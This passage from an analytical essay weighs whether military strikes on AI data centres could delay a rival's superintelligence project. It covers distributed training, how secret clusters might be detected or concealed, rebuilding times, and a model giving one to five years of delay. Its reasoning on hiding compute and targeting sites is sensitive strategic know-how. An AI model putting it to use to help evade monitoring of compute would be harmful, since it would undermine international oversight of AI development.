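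The other solution is to exchange results less often. In a method called DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites average their changes. With an exchange every 500 steps, the 16-second delay in the example would add little to each 5,000 seconds of calculation. But the copies diverge between exchanges, which can make the final model worse. The researchers also first tested the method on models far smaller than the leading ones.

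In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train a model with 10 billion weights on machines on three continents. The chips were busy about 83% of the time, compared with 96% when all the machines were in the United States. The loss of speed was modest, but the model was small. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the largest such runs over the ordinary internet used about a thousandth of the compute of the leading models. It also found that their compute was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for the leading models. If both rates continued, the gap would close in about five years.

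Spreading a training run across many sites greatly reduces what an attacker gains from one strike. Suppose ten equal sites have 90 days of training left and an attack destroys one. If the other nine have the latest checkpoint and can carry on, they finish in 100 days. To double the remaining time, the attacker would have to destroy five sites, perhaps in several countries.

Dispersal complicates the engineering and gives the developer more sites to build, staff and guard. Most American developers are still choosing concentration. The Modern War Institute describes plans for single campuses of 7 to 11 gigawatts, which suggests that their owners, who are far from any current war, care more about cheap power and simple engineering than about the risk of attack.

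### How a secret cluster might be noticed

A developer could also try to keep a cluster secret. About 100,000 H100 chips and their cooling draw roughly 150 megawatts, as much electricity as 110,000 to 150,000 American homes by the Modern War Institute's comparison. Supplying that much power usually requires new grid equipment or a new power station, and both involve many people outside the project. Satellites can photograph the construction. The chips and their servers would cost about $3.5 billion, so a buyer would have to explain a very large order, divert chips from other uses or smuggle them. Staff, contractors and suppliers might talk, and foreign intelligence services would try to recruit them.

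Secrecy also slows the developer down. A secret project cannot easily rent computing power from cloud companies or hire openly, and its researchers cannot discuss their work with outsiders. This isolation hampered several of the biological weapons programmes that Ouagrham-Gormley studied.

Few analysts have estimated the chance of detection, and the available estimates measure different things. Epoch AI estimates that its public database covers 44% of the world's AI compute, which gives some idea of how much outsiders can find without spies, but most of the owners in it were not trying to hide. An intelligence service should be able to find a larger share than that when projects are open, though it might find less if they were secret.

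In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes used three real cases, including the American government's mass surveillance of communications, to estimate how often insiders expose secrets. He calculated that if about 2,500 people shared a secret, there would be only a 5% chance that one of them would expose it within five years. His sample is tiny. He also did not consider foreign agents who offer money for information, so the true risk to a secret AI project is probably higher. Still, his result suggests that we shouldn't assume an insider would expose such a project.

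Inspectors who had a register of all advanced chips could do much better. Yonadav Shavit proposed random checks of this kind in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). If 1% of the registered chips have gone missing and inspectors choose n chips at random, the chance that they find at least one missing is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

For 300 chips, this is 95%, whether the country owns one million or ten million. The method cannot find chips that were never registered, which would include smuggled or secretly manufactured ones.

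Several weak signs can also add up. Suppose, for illustration, that power use, construction, purchases and informants each have a 20% chance per year of exposing a project. If the four are independent, the project has a 59% chance of exposure in the first year and 83% over two years. But a government that is good at suppressing one of these signs is likely to be good at suppressing the others, so the combined chance would be lower.

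States have had mixed success in finding hidden nuclear sites. Israel discovered Syria's reactor before it started up, but American planners knew of only two of Iraq's more than twenty nuclear sites in January 1991. Better algorithms will make AI projects easier to hide. If the computation needed for a given result kept falling by a factor of three each year, a job that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,700 in three years, and those could fit into an ordinary commercial building.

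### Whether threats drive projects into hiding

Commercial pressures in the United States already favour the remote sites that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. The Modern War Institute reports that 67% of planned new facilities there are in rural areas, where energy is cheaper. Large, isolated sites are easy to watch, which helps rivals check what the owner is doing, but they are also easy to hit, so an owner who fears an attack has a reason not to build one.

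The UAE is the first real example of a country rethinking its data centres because of attacks. In April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video threatening the UAE's AI campus, with a map of its undisclosed location. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the map was accurate. Officials had begun reviewing their plans soon after the first Iranian attacks, and by September they were considering dispersed and underground sites. Soliman (2026) argues in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* that the strikes failed to end the Gulf's AI ambitions. The evidence so far supports him, since the threat seems to have changed the project's design more than its size.

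The UAE, however, is protecting its sites from Iranian missiles, not hiding them from its American partners, who supply the chips and can still ask where they are. Dispersal makes a project harder to destroy but not necessarily secret. A state that feared its chip supplier or inspectors would have more reason to conceal its work, as Iraq did after Osirak.

A simple comparison shows when concealment pays. Let a be the chance that an open site is attacked and destroyed, h the share of an open site's work that a secret one could do, and d the chance that an enemy finds the secret site and destroys it. A developer that cares only about the expected amount of work prefers secrecy if

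h × (1 − d) > 1 − a

Suppose secrecy halves the work a project can do, a hidden site has a 30% chance of being discovered, and discovery or attack ends a site's work. Hiding then yields on average 35% of what an undisturbed open site would produce, so it is the better choice only if the owner thinks an open site is more than 65% likely to be attacked. A vague or unlikely threat would therefore leave most projects in the open, but a threat to bomb every large cluster would drive many into hiding, particularly once better algorithms let small secret sites do more of the work.

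A government that wants rivals' clusters to stay visible therefore has to convince their owners that openness makes an attack less likely. Inspections could help if the government promised not to attack any site that passed, and if owners believed the promise. Israel and the United States made such a promise harder to believe in June 2025, when they bombed Iranian nuclear sites that inspectors were visiting regularly.

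## How long a destroyed AI project would take to rebuild

An owner that neither hid nor dispersed its clusters could lose most of its computing power in one attack. The ruined buildings might stay empty for years, but the project could resume once its owner found enough chips elsewhere, and it might need fewer by then.

### What the owner still has

At two bytes each, a trillion model weights fill two terabytes. A checkpoint from which training can resume also records how each weight has recently been changing, so it might fill 16 terabytes. A 10-gigabit-per-second link could copy the checkpoint to another site in under four hours. An owner that made a copy every night would lose about a day of training if the training site were destroyed.

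An owner that kept its checkpoints only at the destroyed cluster would have to repeat the training run. It would not have to repeat the earlier experiments if it had kept their results elsewhere. Repeating the run would take weeks or months once the owner had the chips. It could skip part of the work by starting from someone else's model. Several developers publish model weights for anyone to download, and Wildeford writes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that China could very likely steal an American model.

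Published methods would survive the loss of a project's hardware, and copied code would run as well on new machines as on the old ones if they used the same kind of chip. A developer that had to switch from Nvidia's chips to Google's or Huawei's would have to rewrite some of the code.

AI developers depend on tacit skill too, for example in keeping tens of thousands of chips working together or noticing early that a training run is going wrong. Most of the people with this skill would survive and, like weapons scientists, would probably forget little in a year or two. They are more likely to leave, because they could not run experiments without chips and competitors would offer them jobs. Their departure could ruin the company but barely slow AI development in its country if they joined another developer there. No leading developer has lost most of its compute, so nobody knows how quickly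 its researchers would leave.

### What the owner has to replace

The quickest way to replace a destroyed cluster is to take over one that someone else is already using. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that the leading AI developers use less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest belongs to a few companies. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of all AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A developer with money, or a government with emergency powers, could therefore deal with a few owners rather than hundreds.

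Everything else takes longer.

| What the owner needs | How long it has taken | How the owner might get it sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Chips already running elsewhere | Until the present users give them up | Higher rent or a government order |
| New chips | Up to 11 months in the shortage of 2023, three or four by early 2024 | Taking over orders already in production |
| A new data centre | 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 42 in Germany | Using a site already under construction |
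| A new grid connection | About three years in Scotland, five or more in some other parts of Britain | Generating power on site |
| A new chip factory | About three and a half years for TSMC's first factory in Arizona | Buying from existing factories |

The times for data centres and grid connections come from Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who count from a project's approval to its first running chips. Their figures are rough medians, and individual projects vary widely. OpenAI had the first part of its site in Abilene, Texas, running after 13 months. An owner rebuilding on its old land might save time because it already has permission to build there and perhaps a grid connection. Continued fighting would slow rebuilding. For the Gulf, Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider an extra six months for a short war and a year for a long one.

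The figures for chip waiting times are old, and they apply to customers in an ordinary market. Demand still exceeds supply in late 2026, so a developer without a contract might wait longer, but a government could move that developer to the front of the queue.

Chips usually reach a data centre at the end of construction, so when an attack destroys the running sites, most of the next year's chips are still in factories or on order, and the buildings for them are already being built. If those deliveries continue, the owner recovers much faster than the two years it takes to build an American site from scratch.

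### A worked example

Suppose that a country's compute grows 2.5-fold a year and an attack destroys 90% of it. Call the amount before the attack 1. Without the attack, the country would have 2.5ᵗ after t years, which means that it would have added 2.5ᵗ − 1. If all those new chips still arrive on schedule, the country has

0.1 + (2.5ᵗ − 1) = 2.5ᵗ − 0.9

The country's stock of chips is back at its old level of 1 when 2.5ᵗ − 0.9 = 1, which takes log 1.9 ÷ log 2.5 = 0.70 years, or about 8 months. After two years the stock is 6.25 − 0.9 = 5.35. Without the attack it would have reached 5.35 after log 5.35 ÷ log 2.5 = 1.83 years, so the country is 0.17 years behind, or about 2 months. The country never gets the lost chips back, but they soon become a small share of the stock it would have had.

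If growth has to restart from the surviving tenth, the country has 0.1 × 2.5ᵗ times its old level after t years. It needs log 10 ÷ log 2.5 ≈ 2.5 years to return to that level, and it stays 2.5 years behind as long as the growth rate is the same.

These figures compare amounts of compute, but a project finishes when its chips have done enough total work. By that measure, a project that would have needed two more years without the attack finishes about three and a half months late if new chips arrive on schedule, and about two years and four months late if its compute has to grow again from a tenth of its level before the attack.

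The growth rate is only illustrative. It comes from Epoch AI, which found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The total computing power in use can grow at a different rate, and Epoch AI's *AI chip production* puts that growth at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The next table shows how much the rate matters.

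| Growth per year | Old level returns, chips on schedule | Behind after two years, chips on schedule | Behind if growth restarts from a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 19 months | 15 months | 5.7 years |
| 2.5-fold | 8 months | 2 months | 2.5 years |
| 3.3-fold | 6 months | 1 month | 1.9 years |

An attack causes the longest delay when the industry is growing slowly. If the AI boom ended, destroying the existing chips would cause a much longer delay than it would now.

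The example also leaves out the retirement of old chips, but this makes little difference while growth is fast. If the total grows 2.5-fold a year, chips more than three years old make up only about 6% of it (1 ÷ 2.5³).

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the world's AI chips had reached the computing power of more than 15 million H100s. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates that estimate to 8 January 2026. Extrapolating at 2.5-fold annual growth gives around 37 million a year later. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 72% of the compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Those shares of 15 million would be 10.8 million H100-equivalents in the United States and 1.5 million in China. A tenth of the American total would be 1.1 million.

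How long rebuilding takes depends on who owns the project. New chips could arrive nearly on schedule if the chip factories were undamaged, suppliers kept selling and somebody kept paying. A company that paid for new chips with earnings from its old ones would be closer to starting again from a tenth of its former compute. A country under an effective embargo could recover even more slowly, because its compute might hardly grow at all.

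### Needing fewer chips

While the owner waits, researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation. Estimates of the rate vary widely. The threefold yearly fall that Scher and colleagues cite is at the low end. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in January 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year. In a rough analysis that December, Scher suggested it might be as high as 60-fold for developers catching up with a level others had already reached.

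Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Matching existing models is easier than surpassing them, because a developer can copy methods that worked for others and train on the output of better models. An owner trying to regain its old position would benefit from this, but only until it caught up with the leaders.

The next table applies these rates to a project that has lost 90% of its compute. In the middle column, the project gets no new chips. The last column compares the project with where it would have been without the attack, assuming its compute grows 2.5-fold a year from the surviving tenth.

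| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Surviving tenth can do the old job after | How far behind if growth restarts |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 30 months |
| Threefold | 25 months | 14 months |
| Fourfold | 20 months | 12 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 5 to 6 months |

In the fourfold row, physical compute grows 2.5-fold a year and each chip can do what took four a year earlier. Effective compute therefore grows tenfold a year, so losing 90% of it sets the project back exactly one year.

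These figures underestimate the delay if the attack also slows the search for better methods. Researchers test their ideas on chips, and with a tenth as many they can run fewer and smaller experiments. Suppose the attack halves the pace of improvement, so that a threefold gain takes two years instead of one. A project restarting with a tenth of its chips would then take 19 months instead of 14 to regain its old level of effective compute. Until research recovered, it would also keep falling further behind where it would have been without the attack. Some methods may also help only in very large training runs, which the project could no longer carry out.

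How far an attack sets a project back depends on who else is still working. If an attack hits only one developer, that developer can learn from the papers and models its competitors keep releasing. It would have much less to learn from if attacks destroyed most of the world's large clusters, or if a treaty restricted research as MIRI's draft treaties would.

### A model of strikes on compute

A quantitative model published in 2026 estimates how much later the United States or China would build superintelligence if it lost compute. The model starts with a forecast of the world's compute and divides the total among countries and sites, partly using Epoch AI's data. For algorithmic progress, it uses a separate model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which more compute makes algorithms improve faster.

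The modeller sets a threshold of effective compute, such as the amount needed for superintelligence or for an AI that could do the work of the best human AI researchers, and removes part of a country's compute at a chosen date. The delay D is how much later the country reaches the threshold than it otherwise would have.

The scenarios suggest a delay of roughly one to five years. In the mildest, a country loses 50–90% of its existing compute. Others add the loss of chip production, and the most severe involve the continual destruction of 90% of all new capacity. For an attack in the last year before superintelligence, no scenario produced a delay of more than three years. Destroying existing chips once, even 90% of them, had very little effect by itself, for the reason given in the worked example. Longer delays required an attacker to keep new chips from replacing the old ones.

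The delay also shrinks if the government pools the surviving chips. In the model, the government gives the leading developer nine-tenths of those chips and nine-tenths of all chips built later. The developer stops serving customers and uses all its chips for research. This nearly cancels the effect of a large one-off attack on both data centres and chip production. After some of the smaller attacks, the leading developer ends up with more compute than it would have had without them.

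Real figures make that result plausible. Epoch AI attributes 1.74 million H100-equivalents to OpenAI, which would be 16% of the 10.8 million in the United States if all of them were there. OpenAI used roughly half of its compute for research and development, or 8% of the American total. If an attack destroyed 90% of American compute and a single developer received nine-tenths of the rest for research, that developer would restart with 9% of the original total, slightly more than OpenAI had for research before the attack.

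Those chips would be harder to use. An attacker would presumably hit the largest sites, so the remaining chips would be spread over many smaller ones, and some would be older models. Methods for training across distant sites would help, though training would be slower. Pooling the chips would also take computing power away from hospitals, banks and the armed forces during an emergency, and an American president might need Congress to authorise it. A government could take less than nine-tenths and still shorten the delay considerably.

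### How far to trust the estimate

The range of one to five years comes from changing the size of the attack while keeping most of the model's other assumptions fixed, so it isn't a statistical margin of error. At least one of the model's inputs is consistent with later evidence, though other assumptions are harder to check. The modeller starts with a Chinese share of about 14% of the world's compute and lowers it to 9% by the date of the attack, expecting tighter controls on smuggling and rented chips. Epoch AI estimated a share of 10% from customs records in October 2026.

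#### A defender that races on

In the model, a country that loses its clusters keeps racing and sticks to its original building plans. A government that gave up, or agreed to limits, would take far longer to rebuild or never do so. Syria apparently gave up its nuclear programme after Israel bombed its reactor in 2007, whereas Iraq expanded its programme after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981.

The United States and China seem more likely to respond as Iraq did, since each has the experts and money to continue and would have just been attacked on its own soil. A smaller country with one imported cluster might stop. The assumption also leaves out that a government may have been lukewarm about superintelligence before the attack. If losing its clusters convinced it that the technology was worth fighting a war over, it could move faster than it had planned, and a model that holds the original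 plans fixed would overestimate the delay.

#### Continued funding

The modeller acknowledges that investors and insurers would avoid data centres that might be bombed, and assumes that the government would make up the difference. That would be expensive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the largest American technology companies will spend some $670 billion on data centres in 2026, about 2% of American GDP. In June, Epoch AI found that investment by the five biggest cloud companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. They would then need loans or savings to keep building at that pace, and lenders might well refuse after an attack.

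Insurance would cost more too. One estimate put war insurance in the Gulf at $5 million for every $100 million insured, 19 times the price before the war. At that rate, insuring a $35 billion site would cost $1.75 billion. An owner could afford this if it expected the site to keep operating, since even a 100-megawatt data centre can bring in nearly $200 million a month at first. But repeated attacks would make the investment hopeless for a private company.

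The American government could pay instead. Two per cent of GDP is less than it spends on its armed forces. An emergency programme could also build much less than the industry had planned, because it would need chips for one project rather than for millions of customers. Funding is therefore a weak point for a company acting alone, but probably not for a great power that has decided to continue.

#### Fast research by AI

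The model assumes that AI systems increasingly do the research themselves, so progress accelerates as superintelligence approaches. Because of this assumption, attacks late in development cause no more than three years' delay in the model. How much faster research would go is guesswork. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, published by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, guesses that effective compute would grow about a millionfold in the first year after AI had fully taken over a company's research.

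At a steady pace, a millionfold gain in a year would mean a tenfold gain every two months, so losing 90% of the chips would set a project back about two months. If chips grow 2.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, for combined growth of 7.5-fold, the same loss sets it back 14 months. So people who expect an explosive acceleration should expect a shorter delay from any given attack, if growth continues at the same pace afterward.

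Losing chips could slow rebuilding, because AI systems that do research run on them. A company that lost nine-tenths of its compute could run only a tenth as many of these systems. The model accounts for this but assumes diminishing returns to compute, so a tenth of the compute still produces more than a tenth of the progress. If AI research needs large experiments that reasoning cannot replace, attacks would cause longer delays than the model estimates. Nobody has yet observed research carried out entirely by AI, so neither possibility can be ruled out.

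The model is good evidence for the direction of the effect but weaker evidence for its size, and the estimate of one to five years might be badly wrong in either direction. The model supports MIRI's doubt that sabotage can stop a determined rival from building superintelligence, and therefore the doubts about deterrence by denial.

### Compared with weapons programmes

AI differs from nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in ways that mostly favour the owner who wants to rebuild.

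| | AI project | Nuclear programme | Chemical programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know-how | Much of it in code, which works equally well when copied | Designs are easy to copy, practical skill is not | Basic chemistry is widely known |
| Finished product | Weights, which the owner can copy but cannot use without chips | Uranium or plutonium, which the owner can hide but not copy | Agents, which the owner can hide but not copy |
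| Equipment | Few makers, huge civilian sales | Few legal sellers | Mostly ordinary industrial equipment |
| Work needed later on | Falls every year as algorithms improve | Stays about the same | Stays about the same |

The last row shows how rebuilding an AI project would differ from rebuilding the nuclear programs of Iraq or Iran. A bomb needs as much fissile material today as it did in 1981, but as algorithms improve, an AI project could regain its earlier capabilities with less hardware than it lost.

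A developer can also rebuild faster because companies all over the world buy AI chips for ordinary business. It can look for replacements among existing chips, and its own government can order companies to hand theirs over. Iraq, by contrast, had to buy centrifuge parts in secret because hardly anyone else had a use for them.

An AI project is also most vulnerable in its supply of chips. Nobody can make advanced chips in a workshop, and a country cut off from them can't easily switch to another method the way Iraq did when it switched from a reactor to enrichment. A Chinese developer left with only Huawei's chips would suffer most. Keeping chips from an owner for years would delay rebuilding more than any single attack, but it would require the kind of lasting control that inspectors and sanctions imposed on Iraq after 1991. Supporters of deterrence have not generally planned for this. *On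 the rationality of deterring ASI*, which defends the MAIM proposal, calls keeping compute from powerful states "worth considering", but says its proposals focus on rogue states and non-state groups.

Iran could finish enriching its uranium for bombs with a modest number of surviving centrifuges, but a copied model may need thousands of chips to do research on a large scale. The model's weights are easier to preserve, though, because the owner can make a hundred copies and needs only one to survive, while a buried stockpile of uranium stays in one place until somebody moves it.

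### What the time could be used for

A delay longer than the leader's head start could let a rival catch up, but China would probably be harmed too if it attacked American clusters. It depends heavily on American-designed chips, so an attack that cut the supply of those chips would hurt its own projects, and the United States would probably strike China's remaining clusters in return. The modeller considers a Chinese attack almost infeasible for these reasons, and because China would have to hit dozens of sites inside a stronger nuclear power.

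Governments could also use the time to negotiate. Having shown that it would use force, the attacker might persuade the attacked country to accept inspections, and it could offer to stop attacking in return for limits on both countries. But a country that agreed only because it feared another attack would have a strong incentive to cheat. The modeller expects the attacked country to move its best projects into protected sites under military control and to look for AI that could defeat the attacker. Iran's refusal since June 2025 to let inspectors into its bombed sites somewhat supports that pessimism.

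Safety researchers might gain least from the delay. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects the idea that countries should race, but it sets out a serious argument that supporters of racing use. They argue that slowing AI also slows safety work, because researchers need advanced systems to study and may one day need them as assistants. An attack on compute could make this worse by taking away the chips safety researchers use for experiments.

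The argument is less convincing for problems that researchers can study in existing models, because the weights would survive. If the United States kept 1.1 million H100-equivalents after an attack and set aside a tenth of them for safety research, safety researchers would have 110,000, more than the largest data centre in the world held in August 2024. But a government pooling every chip it could find to catch up would be unlikely to spare them.
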